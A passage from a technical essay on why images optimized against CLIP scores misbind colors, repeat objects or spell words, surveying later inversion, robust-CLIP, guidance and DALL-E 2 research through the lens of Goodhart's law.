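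A tie in score explains why a search doesn't correct an error, but not why the error arises. If nothing else favored either arrangement, the colors would end up on the right objects about half the time. The errors have to come from the starting point and the generator. In a search that starts from random curves, a red patch may lie where the sphere takes shape. A generator that learned from photographs may produce a yellow banana more easily than a blue one, so a prompt for "a blue banana and a yellow cup" would probably come out wrong more often than one for "a yellow banana and a blue cup". Running both prompts with many seeds and counting the errors would test this.

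### When spreading a color raises the score

The same assumption leads to a different result when the prompt describes one object and the picture contains another. Suppose the prompt is "a blue chair", the picture also has a table, and the vectors for all concepts have length 1 and are at right angles. With **h** for chair, **t** for table and **w** for brown, the picture of a blue chair and a brown table has the score

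$$\frac{(\mathbf b+\mathbf h)\cdot(\mathbf b+\mathbf h+\mathbf w+\mathbf t)}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt4}=\frac{2}{\sqrt8}\approx0.71$$

If the table is blue as well, the picture contains blue twice, and the score is

$$\frac{(\mathbf b+\mathbf h)\cdot(2\mathbf b+\mathbf h+\mathbf t)}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt6}=\frac{3}{\sqrt{12}}\approx0.87$$

Here, coloring the table blue is an error that raises the score, because it adds something that matches the prompt and removes something that doesn't. This could explain the blue bottle and blue end table in Shane's picture of a blue wooden chair. Removing the table would raise the score further, to 1, but changing a color may be easier for the search than erasing an object. The calculation ignores any component that ties blue to the chair, and nobody has scored Shane's picture with the table recolored.

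### Why repeated objects can score higher

Sums can also favor repetition. Let **a** be the vector of the object in the prompt and **g** the vector of an unrelated background, both of length 1 and at right angles. If a picture has *n* copies of the object, its score is

$$\frac{\mathbf a\cdot(n\mathbf a+\mathbf g)}{\lVert n\mathbf a+\mathbf g\rVert}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2+1}}$$

This is 0.71 for one copy, 0.89 for two, 0.95 for three and 0.997 for twelve, so most of the gain comes from the first few copies. The derivation doesn't involve crops, so this effect could add to the effect of averaging over them.

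The formula gives a higher score when the subject makes up a larger share of the picture. A single sailboat on a blank page would score 1, and enlarging one boat could help as much as adding others. Whether the picture ends up with one large boat or several depends on which is easier to produce with the generator. CLIPDraw's curves start out scattered across the page, so turning several groups of strokes into boats may be easier than clearing everything away from one. BigGAN more readily produces a single object in the center. This would fit Frans and colleagues' finding that drawings made of curves repeated objects more often than images from BigGAN or VQGAN did.

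The derivation's weakest point is its assumption that each copy adds the same full vector. Uselis and colleagues tested whether a scene's embedding behaves like a sum of object vectors by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. On rendered shapes, when the two objects shared no concept, the edited embedding was closest to the intended scene's embedding essentially every time. When the objects shared a color or shape, this fell to 38 percent. Two identical boats share every concept, so the second may add much less than the first.

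The background might also matter less than it does in the formula, because each new boat covers some of the sea and the sea is itself related to sailboats. Repetition raises the score more if the added copies shrink the background, but less if the background already matches the prompt.

A caption may also imply a number. In CLIP's training data, "a sailboat" presumably went with one boat more often than with twelve, so its embedding may contain a component for a single object. Suppose this component is at right angles to the others, has ε times the length of the object's vector, and appears in the embedding of a picture with one boat but not of a picture with several. The scores for one boat and for *n* boats are then

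$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\varepsilon^2}{2+\varepsilon^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n}{\sqrt{(1+\varepsilon^2)(n^2+1)}}$$

One boat outscores two if ε is above about 0.62, and outscores any number of boats if ε is at least 0.79. For one boat to win, the component for number would have to be more than half as long as the component for the boat, which seems unlikely for a model that can barely count. But the sailboat drawing changed when Frans and colleagues penalized "many sailboats", which suggests that the component for number may not be zero.

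A similar argument might apply to the parts of an object. If the vector for "giraffe" were close to a sum of vectors for spots, a long neck and thin legs, a picture with these parts scattered would score about as high as one with a whole giraffe. Uselis and colleagues tested colors, shapes and species, not parts of animals, so this is still a guess.

### Adding two prompts

Averaging the losses of two prompts is roughly like searching for an image that matches the sum of their embeddings. When Crowson and colleagues averaged the losses, the image resembled the one generated from a single sentence combining both prompts. This held for the watercolor of a baseball game and for "a charcoal drawing" with "a farm". The combined sentence's embedding therefore probably points in much the same direction as that sum.

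Prompts about style are a weak test of this. A style applies to the whole picture, so charcoal cannot end up on the wrong object, and adding separate prompts together loses little of the sentence's meaning. Crowson and colleagues also compared only a few pictures by eye. A harder test would add "a red cube" to "a blue sphere" and compare the result with pictures for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and for the swapped version, "a blue cube and a red sphere". If the full sentence put the colors on the right objects no more often than the four separate prompts "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" did, its grammar would have contributed nothing.

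The text embeddings provide better evidence. Uselis and colleagues took object vectors from single-object captions and used them to replace an object in the embeddings of two-object captions. When the two objects in the caption shared no concept, the edited embedding was closest to the intended caption 96 percent of the time.

### Types of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can destroy its relationship to the goal. Here the proxy is the CLIP score, and the goal is a picture that matches the prompt.

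| Type | What goes wrong | Example with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it | The top-scoring picture out of many finished ones |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in unusual cases, where the usual relationship no longer holds | Nonsense drawings made without augmentation; a frame full of sailboats |
| Causal | An intervention raises the score without bringing about what normally causes a high score | Wood grain in place of a chair |
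| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy | paint.wtf players who wrote words in their drawings |

Regressional errors are unavoidable with an imperfect judge but fairly mild. If the real match and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations σ_M and σ_e, the expected match of a selected picture exceeds the average by

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

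times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. When the two vary equally, half of a picture's lead is error, but the picture is still likely to be better than average. That agrees with the experiment in which choosing among Stable Diffusion's pictures by CLIP score improved the human ratings.

The wood grain fits the causal type because a search changes pictures instead of choosing among existing ones. In photographs, a wooden chair causes the grain, and the grain raises the score for "a wooden chair". A search can produce the grain without the chair. Manheim and Garrabrant call this intervening on an intermediary, a variable on the causal path from the goal to the metric. It can happen even if the judge correctly associates grain with wooden chairs in photographs. The blue table also fits this type if its color raises the score without making the chair any bluer.

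Repetition fits the extremal type less well than the nonsense drawings do. A dozen sailboats may be outside the range in which CLIP learned what "a sailboat" looks like, but two are not. If the formula for repeated objects is right, CLIP already gives the wrong answer when it compares one boat with two, and the search only enlarges an error that CLIP makes on ordinary images.

The swapped colors hardly fit any of Manheim and Garrabrant's types. Their definition requires optimization to break an existing relationship between the metric and the goal. If the two arrangements always scored the same, the score never indicated which was right, so there was no relationship to break. The closest match is their case where the goal depends on several factors and the metric reflects only some of them. They count this as a worse form of the regressional type.

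Despite their name, adversarial images don't belong to the adversarial type in the Goodhart taxonomy, because gradient ascent has no goals of its own. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* tentatively objects that this type is defined by agents, while the regressional and extremal types are defined by statistics. This difference can be awkward when pictures contain writing. A paint.wtf player who adds the word "raccoon" to a drawing is an adversary, but CLIPDraw also produced letters resembling "Yeti" for a prompt about a yeti. If the letters raised the score in both cases, the judge made the same error, and the two pictures belong to different types only because the player had a motive.

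## Later experiments that recover images from CLIP without a generator

When BigGAN or VQGAN produces a malformed giraffe, the fault may come from what the generator learned from photographs. Researchers can rule this out by removing the trained generator and optimizing the pixels directly. The image then depends only on CLIP, the search method and any image prior the researchers add, such as a preference for smooth areas. That preference contains no information about giraffes, so the shape of any giraffe that appears must come from CLIP. When researchers use this kind of search to find out what a model associates with a text, they call it inversion.

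From the start, people tried to recover images from CLIP without a trained generator. Deep Daze used none, and the raw-pixel version of CLIPDraw produced textures without a composition. Direct search against CLIP remains in use for design, and *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) describes CLIP as a "visual judge". After 2022, searches over plain pixels began to produce recognizable scenes.

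### The big kitten and the small dog

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, searched for the image *x* that maximizes

$$S(A(x))-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\beta\lVert x\rVert_1$$

where *S* is the CLIP score for the prompt and *A* is a random augmentation. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so the second term penalizes speckle. The last term penalizes large pixel values. Each step averages over several augmented copies.

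The search starts from random noise at 64 by 64 pixels, moves to 128 by 128 after step 900 and to 224 by 224 after step 1,800, and stops after step 3,400. In the first stage, the image has only 12,288 color values, about 8 percent as many as the final image. The rough layout therefore has to form before the search can add fine detail.

The pictures were much better than the raw-pixel pictures of 2021. For "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals", the search produced a recognizable panda scientist with chemicals. It also combined a castle with balloons and a snail with a harp, and its portraits of famous actors were easy to identify. The search had no generator that could have learned to blend concepts, so the blending must come from CLIP's score.

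The pictures also depended on which version of CLIP was the judge. Versions trained on 12 or 15 million captioned images gave worse results than OpenAI's, which was trained on 400 million. The collections also differ in content, so their size may not be the only reason. In another test, Kazemi and colleagues used celebrities' names as prompts and counted how many of 100 pictures a filter flagged as sexual. For one actress, the count was 94 with OpenAI's CLIP and 43 with a model of the same design trained on other data. Such differences are hard to attribute to the penalties on speckle and large pixel values.

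The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats the prompt more like a set of words than a sentence. They show one other failure of this kind, with a prompt for a mannequin in a black leather jacket and a gold pleated skirt.

The dog and the kitten are better evidence about CLIP than similar mistakes from 2021 because several other explanations don't apply. There was no generator that might have been biased toward large kittens. The augmentations did not include mirror images, and they enlarged the picture by at most 20 percent, so most copies showed nearly the whole scene. The swap therefore can't have come from small crops that were each optimized to show a separate animal.

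Chance could have produced the wrong picture, though. If the score didn't depend on which animal is big or which one chases, four arrangements would score equally well, and three of them would be wrong. A single wrong picture is therefore likely with such a judge, but a judge that slightly favored the right arrangement could also produce one. Kazemi and colleagues don't report a failure rate for the prompt, the score of a correct picture, or the result of reversing the prompt.

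They did count results for another prompt, "A successful student in university". A second CLIP model classified 98 of the 100 pictures they made as showing a man. The prompt leaves the student's gender open, but a search looks for the highest score rather than sampling from all the pictures that fit, so even a slight preference in the judge can decide nearly every run. The same counting method would not work well for the dog and the kitten, because a CLIP model would have to judge who is chasing whom, and CLIP is bad at that.

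Kazemi and colleagues warn that behavior they found by generating images may not appear when CLIP is used in other ways. For example, the filter flagged the pictures from three separate runs of the prompt "A beautiful landscape" as sexual. The words closest to the prompt's embedding were harmless ones such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the picture's embedding included many obscenities. An image embedding can have a high cosine similarity with the prompt's embedding and still point largely elsewhere. At a cosine of 0.5, the part at right angles to the prompt's embedding is 0.87 times as long as the whole image embedding, and the score doesn't limit the direction of that part.

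### Images built from layers of different resolution

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognizable pictures in only 100 steps by changing how the search represents an image. Their image is a sum of 224 layers. The coarsest has a single pixel, the next has 2 by 2, and the finest has 224 by 224. The program enlarges every layer to full size and adds them:

$$I=\frac12+\frac12\tanh\left(\sum_{r=1}^{224}\operatorname{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

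Here *P*ᵣ is the layer with *r* by *r* pixels, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) keeps every color value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once.

The layers don't exclude any picture, since the finest layer alone could produce all of them. They give the search about 11.3 million numbers to adjust instead of 150,528, and they change how fast different patterns grow. Take an image of four pixels, with one layer of 2 by 2 numbers and another layer of a single number that is added to all four pixels. If the score's gradient is 1 for every pixel, one step of gradient ascent raises each number in the fine layer by one step size. It raises the single number by four step sizes, because its gradient is the sum of the four, so each pixel gets brighter by five step sizes. If the gradient is 1 for two pixels and −1 for the other two, the sum is zero, so the single number stays the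 same and each pixel changes by only one step size.

Broad areas of light and color therefore form much faster than fine speckle. This calculation leaves out the tanh, and Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the layers work so well.

The program also shifts the picture at random, adds noise, and averages over 32 copies and three CLIP models. To see what each part contributed, Fort and Whitaker tried to make the same picture in three ways. Optimizing the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern. Adding augmentations and several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers as well gave a natural-looking image.

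In an earlier comparison, the parts of the method contributed differently. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, used a prompt for a photo of the University of Cambridge and added one part at a time. Optimizing pixels alone produced noise, and adding random noise during the search produced a hint of structure. Adding random shifts produced the shapes of buildings, and adding the layers turned these into a clear picture. The buildings therefore appeared before the layers, the image prior that is supposed to explain them, were added. Both comparisons consist of one picture per setting, without scores.

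Fort and Whitaker also examined how the contrast in their pictures divides between coarse and fine patterns. In photographs, the power at a spatial frequency *f* (how often a pattern repeats across the picture) is roughly proportional to 1/*f*², so patterns twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. A picture from Direct Ascent Synthesis followed the same rule. This doesn't necessarily reflect anything CLIP learned, because layers that favor broad patterns would push the result in this direction with any judge. Running the same search against an untrained network would show how much of the match comes from these layers. The rule also doesn't depend on where the patterns are, so a photograph with its patterns shifted at random can have exactly the same power at every frequency but no longer depict anything.

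### Overlaid scenes and written words

Fort and Whitaker added weighted phrases to the prompt. For a varied set of 18 pictures, they gave "multiple exposure" and "Optical Character Recognition" weights of −0.3 each. They explain that this keeps the search from stacking several scenes in one image or spelling out the prompt in text. For pictures of national flags, they also added "cohesive single subject" with a weight of 0.6.

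These corrections suggest that the search still tends toward overlaid scenes and written words after the noise is gone. That fits the pictures of 2021, when CLIPDraw drew many sailboats for a prompt that asked for one and wrote letters resembling "Yeti". An overlaid scene may match the prompt several times over, and a written word matches it without a drawing of the object. The new image prior does little to prevent either, since large letters and overlaid buildings consist of the broad shapes that the layers favor.

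The random shifts may also encourage stacking. The program makes a 336-by-336-pixel picture, scores randomly placed 224-by-224 windows, and keeps only the center at the end. On average, a window contains about 77 percent of the final picture. As with the 2021 crops, some windows can miss a subject near the edge, so a second copy can improve the score.

The corrections work only if CLIP's embedding of an image reflects that it contains writing or overlaid scenes. So the embedding captures these faults, but the score for the plain prompt doesn't penalize them enough. Fort and Whitaker had to notice and name the faults themselves. They don't report how often the faults occurred without the corrections, so the negative weights show which problems they expected but not how common those problems were.

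They credit the method with "compositional understanding" because its volcano scenes balance foreground and background and its views of Cambridge have convincing perspective. But neither prompt assigns different attributes to two objects, so these examples don't test attribute binding.

Their reconstructions of existing pictures are more informative about layout. They used a picture's embedding as the target instead of a text's, and the search recovered the main elements of the scene and their overall arrangement from 512 numbers. With the same search and layers, CLIP's image embeddings can evidently specify a good deal of layout, which agrees with the probes that found information about binding in them. The result also suggests a way to locate the fault in the dog and kitten picture. If a search toward the embedding of a real photograph of a big dog chasing a kitten recovered the right roles,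 but a search toward the sentence did not, the fault would probably not be in the image encoder.

### Judges trained to resist small changes

Augmentations and layers make it harder for a search to exploit tiny pixel changes. Another approach is to retrain the judge so that such changes affect its score less. *CLIPAG* does this with adversarial training, which alternates between attacking the model and correcting it:

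$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,t)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le1.5}\;\mathcal L_\theta(x+\delta,\,t)$$

For each image *x* with caption *t*, the inner step finds the small change δ to the image that most weakens its match with the caption. The outer step adjusts the image encoder's weights θ so that the altered image still matches its caption, while the text encoder stays fixed. The limit of 1.5 on the length of δ allows a typical change of about one brightness level per color value.

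The researchers then replaced CLIP with the retrained model in CLIPDraw and made drawings for 100 prompts. They tested whether two other CLIP models, which had not guided the search, could pick each drawing's prompt from the 100. A random guess would be right 1 percent of the time.

| Judge that guided CLIPDraw | Augmentation | Right prompt according to ConvNeXt (%) | Right prompt according to ViT-H/14 (%) |
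|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2 | 1 |
| CLIPAG | No | 19 | 32 |
| CLIP | Yes | 31 | 70 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52 | 72 |

Without augmentation, the other two models did not recognize the drawings guided by ordinary CLIP, which confirms what Frans and colleagues had seen by eye. Retraining the judge without augmentation helped a lot, but using augmentation with ordinary CLIP helped more. With augmentation, the measured benefit of retraining differed between the other two models. The difference between 70 and 72 percent is too small to be meaningful with 100 drawings.

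The CLIPAG paper shows better-looking pictures from VQGAN+CLIP when CLIPAG replaces CLIP as the judge, with the same seed and settings. For 100 COCO captions, the average cosine similarity between image and caption, measured by ViT-H/14, rose only from 0.334 to 0.343. Searching over pixels with CLIPAG and no generator gave 0.368. The average cosine doesn't measure whether the new judge removed repeated objects or put colors in the right places.

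The pixel pictures have the same mismatch between score and appearance as some earlier methods. On 30,000 COCO captions, they had a higher CLIP score than the large generator CogView (34.7 against 33.2, where 100 is a perfect match), but they were less like real photographs. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is better when lower, was 42.3 against CogView's 27.1. The paper attributes this to a tendency toward colorful, cartoonish pictures.

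These images also contained writing. One had an attempt at the word "fiesta", and others spelled "town" and "tower", all words from the captions. Retraining against changes of one brightness level would probably not prevent this, since large letters are a much bigger change. The failures shown in the paper include images for captions about an old woman on a bench raising her hand and two chefs cooking while a colleague uses a phone. Both captions require particular people to do particular things, but these are only a few examples, and the paper does not test binding.

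The follow-up paper, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), evaluates a further-trained model, CLIP-JEM, on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether generated pictures have the right colors, shapes, textures and relations. It compares CLIP-JEM with other image generators. Finding out whether resistance to small changes improves binding would also require comparing judges that differ only in that resistance, using the same search and prompts.

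Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, studied several retrained versions of CLIP. In their main method, the new encoder φ has to reproduce the original encoder's embedding even after an attack. Training minimizes

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le4/255}\;\lVert\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\varphi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

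which allows each color value to change by up to four brightness levels. This training uses no captions. Because the new model imitates the old embeddings of ordinary images, it has little reason to become better at binding, and one should expect red cubes and blue cubes to confuse it about as much as before.

Croce and colleagues started from a slightly noisy gray image and adjusted its pixels to match a text, without augmentation. Ordinary CLIP produced noise, while the retrained models produced recognizable people and paintings. When they averaged over 32 augmented copies, as *CLIPAG* had done, ordinary CLIP also produced meaningful pictures, though with more fine noise. Recognizable pictures therefore don't require a retrained model or layers of different resolution.

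They also reconstructed 100 photographs from their embeddings and used several models to measure how similar the results were to the originals. Ordinary CLIP's reconstructions, which looked like noise, had an average similarity of 0.99 when measured with ordinary CLIP, 0.34 with the retrained CLIP and 0.07 with DINO, an image model trained without captions. The retrained CLIP's reconstructions, which people could recognize, had a similarity of 0.70 when measured with ordinary CLIP and 0.43 with DINO. Ordinary CLIP scored the noise well above the recognizable pictures, partly because only the noise had been optimized against it.

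Some of the retrained model's reconstructions were mirror images of the original. Croce and colleagues treat this as a harmless variation, which it is for many photographs, but it would be a serious problem for a prompt that specifies left and right. The search used no random flips, so the embedding must be nearly the same for some pictures and their mirror images. Removing flips from a program like VQGAN-CLIP might therefore do little to put objects on the correct side.

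### The layers of a vision-language model

In January 2026, researchers applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to a different kind of model. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. It divides an image into patches and processes them together with words in 34 successive layers. (These are stages of computation, unlike the layers of pixels in Direct Ascent Synthesis.)

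For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the model's internal activity at one stage and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then searched for an image whose patches produced similar activity at that stage, on a weighted average. They repeated this at seven stages for more than 100 concepts and asked GPT-5 what each picture showed.

When GPT-5 was told the category, such as "animal", it recognized more than half of the animals and activities and about 70 percent of the seasons from the first stage. Recognition fell sharply in the middle stages for GPT-5, but not for InternVL 3, a second model tested on animals. Famous people were almost never recognizable. The hints inflate some of these rates, since random guessing among four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognizable.

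Two familiar faults appeared in these pictures even though the judge was not CLIP. The first was that many contained the written name of the concept. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many, so some of GPT-5's correct answers may have come from reading the word. The second was fragmentation. An average over patches depends only weakly on where the matching patches are, so joining them into one object does little to raise the score. The researchers gave patches near the center more weight to get one object there rather than "fragmented patterns".

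People could not easily recognize many of the pictures that GPT-5 identified. Every target was a single concept, so the study didn't test whether the model could guide a search to put two attributes on the right objects.

### CLIP's knowledge or the added priors

Fort and Whitaker interpret their pictures as evidence that CLIP contains rich knowledge of what scenes look like, which earlier searches failed to extract. One could object that the layers, augmentations and corrective prompts make the pictures coherent, and that CLIP contributes little more than it did in 2021.

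The evidence favors Fort and Whitaker on the appearance of objects. Neither a penalty on speckle nor a stack of blurry layers contains information about what a panda or the buildings of Cambridge look like, so that information presumably comes from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models worked particularly badly with their method, for no obvious reason, which would be strange if the layers mostly determined the results.

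But when nothing restrains the search, optimizing against the same CLIP model produces noise. Coherent scenes score well, but CLIP can score this noise even higher. The priors matter because they keep the search away from it.

The case for CLIP is much weaker when the image must show one whole subject instead of several. Fort and Whitaker asked for a "cohesive single subject" and penalized multiple exposures, and Wybitul and colleagues favored the center of the frame. The researchers added these preferences after seeing, or at least expecting, what the score alone would produce. Neither the layers nor the augmentations specify which animal is big and which one chases, and the one published picture is wrong on this point.

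Optimizing raw pixels failed in 2021 partly because the search was too limited. CLIP scored only about 2,000 copies of the picture in each run of CLIPDraw's raw-pixel version. Direct Ascent Synthesis uses about 9,600 scores per picture, and Croce and colleagues' search with ordinary CLIP used 32,000. A limited search is a less convincing explanation for the repeated subjects and written words in pictures from VQGAN and BigGAN. Those generators already kept out most of the noise, and later researchers still had to suppress the same faults by hand.

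## Other kinds of search against CLIP and against later judges

Searches differ in how strongly they optimize a judge's score and in how far they let the picture stray from ordinary images. Optimizing raw pixels for hundreds of steps is strong optimization that leaves the picture almost unconstrained. In 2021 and 2022, other researchers used CLIP with less optimization, and developers have since trained image generators against newer vision-language judges. A fault that appears with CLIP even when nobody optimizes its score can be explained without gradient ascent, and one that returns with a different judge can't be peculiar to CLIP.

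### Choosing among finished pictures

Selecting among finished pictures is the weakest form of optimization against the judge. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes the first DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter transformer that predicts 1,024 codes from a caption, which a decoder turns into a picture. The researchers usually generated 512 pictures per caption and kept those that CLIP scored highest.

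If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 512 pictures scores about 3.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 32 about 2.1. Selection also can't create a picture the generator would never make. If DALL-E produces a certain kind of nonsense once in a million draws, it can be selected at most about once in 2,000 rounds of 512, however high CLIP scores it. Gradient ascent has no such limit, because it can construct a picture that random sampling would practically never produce.

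Two automatic measures of realism and variety improved as the number of candidates rose to 32, then began to level off. Neither measure uses the caption, so human ratings are more informative. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, asked raters to compare DALL-E's pictures with those of GLIDE, OpenAI's next text-to-image model. Without selection, DALL-E won 17 percent of the comparisons for match with the caption, counting ties as half a win. With selection by CLIP, it won 29 percent. For realism, its share rose only from 9 to 11 percent, and with less random sampling it fell from 16 to 13 percent. Selection by CLIP therefore improved the match with the caption but did not noticeably improve realism.

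DALL-E also attached attributes to the wrong objects. For "an illustration of a baby hedgehog in a christmas sweater walking a dog", it sometimes put sweaters on both animals or drew a hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. These errors resemble the blue furniture around Shane's blue chair, but here no search had altered the image to add a sweater to the dog. DALL-E takes the caption as input and may have made the mistake before CLIP scored anything. CLIP could still have made the mistake more common among the selected images by scoring pictures with two sweaters higher. Comparing the error rate among all 512 candidates with the rate among the top few would show whether it did.

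### Search that uses only the scores

Tian and Ha (2021), in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, kept CLIP as the judge but did without its gradient. Their pictures consist of transparent triangles, usually 50, each with ten adjustable numbers for its corners, color and opacity. The program makes random changes to all the numbers, scores the resulting pictures, and shifts the numbers in the direction that tended to go with higher scores. In its basic form, the method relies on the identity

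$$\nabla_z\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(z+\sigma\eta)\right]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(z+\sigma\eta)\,\eta\right]$$

where *z* holds the triangles' numbers, *F* is the score of the picture they produce, η is a list of standard normal random numbers and σ sets the size of the changes. If pictures with a certain triangle further to the right score higher on average, the triangle moves right.

The method therefore still follows a gradient, but of a score averaged over many slightly different arrangements. An arrangement that scores well only when every triangle is exactly in place gains little. Tian and Ha still averaged each score over random crops to prevent overfitting and keep the search stable, so their pictures can't show what happens without crops.

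After 2,000 steps, the prompts "Self" and "Human" gave human shapes and "Walt Disney Land" gave the outline of a castle. Adding triangles did not always help, and a picture of Tokyo made with 200 came out poorly, perhaps because so many overlapping triangles are hard to arrange. Tian and Ha also compared their method with gradient ascent, using 200 triangles. Both produced pictures that fit the text, but their method gave clearer boundaries between shapes. They judged this by eye and ran no human ratings. Their prompts name a person, a place or a building and never give different attributes to two objects, so they don't test binding either.

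A side experiment without CLIP is more useful for explaining the pictures of 2021. Tian and Ha had both methods copy existing pictures, scoring the triangles by how closely their pixels matched the target. The two methods came about equally close, but gradient ascent tended to add textures that weren't in the target, especially in the background. Some unwanted texture can therefore come from the way gradients move overlapping shapes, whichever judge is used.

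### Guiding a diffusion model

GLIDE allows a closer look at what CLIP's gradient does when a strong generator holds it in check. GLIDE is a diffusion model that learned from captioned pictures, so it would aim at the prompt even without CLIP. In CLIP guidance, each step shifts the model's prediction toward a higher CLIP score:

$$\hat\mu=\mu(x_t\mid c)+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\left(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\right)$$

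Here *x*ₜ is the noisy picture, *c* the caption, μ the model's prediction for the next picture and Σ the variance of the step. The functions *f* and *g* are CLIP's image and text encoders, and *s* sets the guidance strength. After each shift, the diffusion model makes a new prediction, which tends to pull the picture back toward pictures like those in its training data.

Classifier-free guidance uses no judge. The model predicts the noise ε in the picture twice, once with the caption and once with an empty caption (∅), and exaggerates the difference:

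$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\left(\varepsilon(x_t\mid c)-\varepsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\right)$$

As Nichol and colleagues increased each method's strength, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. They suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial images and asked people to compare the pictures, using each method at the strength raters had liked best. The table gives each method's lead over unguided pictures in Elo points, which are calculated from wins and losses.

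| Lead over unguided pictures | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 15.4 | 171.3 |
| Match with the caption | 135.5 | 217.1 |

These ratings imply that raters would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance about 71 percent of the time for realism and 62 percent for match with the caption, but CLIP guidance had the higher CLIP score.

Judging by its lead, CLIP guidance would still beat no guidance about 69 percent of the time on caption match, but only 52 percent of the time on realism. Selection showed the same pattern. "Adversarial" may therefore be too strong a word for most of these pictures, since they fit their captions better than unguided ones did, though by less than one would expect from CLIP's scores.

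Nichol and colleagues guided GLIDE with a large CLIP model that they had trained on noisy pictures, but computed the scores with a different model, OpenAI's public ViT-B/16. With Dream Fields, scoring with a second version of CLIP had shown that much of the apparent success was specific to the first. With GLIDE, ViT-B/16 also favored the guided pictures. Half of the guiding model's main training data came from the collection used for CLIP, so the two models probably shared some errors.

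Crowson and colleagues' raters preferred the other kind of guidance, but they rated the small public version of GLIDE, whose training data OpenAI had filtered to remove pictures of people, among other things. A CLIP model trained on unfiltered pictures could supply some of what the generator lacked, and in OpenAI's own tests it helped the filtered model produce recognizable facial expressions.

Nichol and colleagues also compared guidance by their noise-trained CLIP with a popular program of Crowson's that guided a diffusion model with ordinary CLIP. Judging by eye, their method gave pictures of equal or higher quality without the augmentations and extra penalties that Crowson's program needed. They think ordinary CLIP gives poor gradients on the noisy and blurred pictures that occur halfway through a run, which it never trained on. The same problem could affect the early steps of the 2021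 programs, many of which started from noise or random curves. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise training, because it also changed the resolution and added a separate model to enlarge the pictures.

### Generating from an embedding

DALL-E 2 uses CLIP without repeatedly adjusting an image to raise its CLIP score. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's two models. The first, called the prior, takes a caption and predicts the CLIP embedding of a matching picture. The second, the decoder, is a diffusion model that turns this embedding into a picture. The system uses CLIP's score only to choose between two embeddings from the prior, keeping the one closer to the caption's embedding.

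In a search from 2021, the target is the text's embedding instead, although the embeddings of real photographs are far from those of their captions. Ramesh and colleagues gave a small decoder the text's embedding as if it were a picture's. The results were reasonable but less like real photographs, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 16.55, compared with 7.99 when the prior supplied the embedding. An embedding that perfectly matches the text's is therefore not the best description of a good picture.

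An image's CLIP embedding can hold information that barely affects its score for a label. Ramesh and colleagues used a known trick, a picture of an apple with the word "iPod" over it. Given three labels to choose from, CLIP put 99.98 percent on "iPod" and 0.02 percent on "Granny Smith". But when the decoder made new pictures from the same embedding, it usually produced apples and never iPods, so the embedding still recorded the apple. A search for a high "iPod" score could have stopped once the word appeared in the image, without ever producing a picture of an iPod.

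#### A red cube on a blue cube

Misbinding persisted without the search. With the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 had more trouble than GLIDE giving each cube the right color. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this happens because a CLIP embedding doesn't explicitly bind attributes to objects. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) also found CLIP no better than chance at binding. It points to DALL-E 2's use of CLIP's text encoder as a possible cause, since GLIDE's text encoder was trained together with its image model.

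The text encoder can't be the whole explanation, because the same confusion occurred without a prompt. Ramesh and colleagues encoded existing pictures with CLIP and had the decoder reconstruct them. In two of the three examples they print, the reconstructions mix up the colors of two objects. In the third, they don't reliably keep the objects' relative size. The process involved no score and no search for a better picture, so the errors must have come from the image embedding or the decoder.

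The image embedding may still have contained the information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained probes that, in simple scenes, could nearly always tell from CLIP's image embeddings which color belonged to which object. They used a different version of CLIP from the one in DALL-E 2, so DALL-E 2's embeddings may still have lacked this information. Or the decoder may have failed to use information that was there. Like CLIP, it learned mostly from ordinary pictures, in which an object's kind usually suggests its color. Training a probe on DALL-E 2's own embeddings would show whether the colors were missing or unused.

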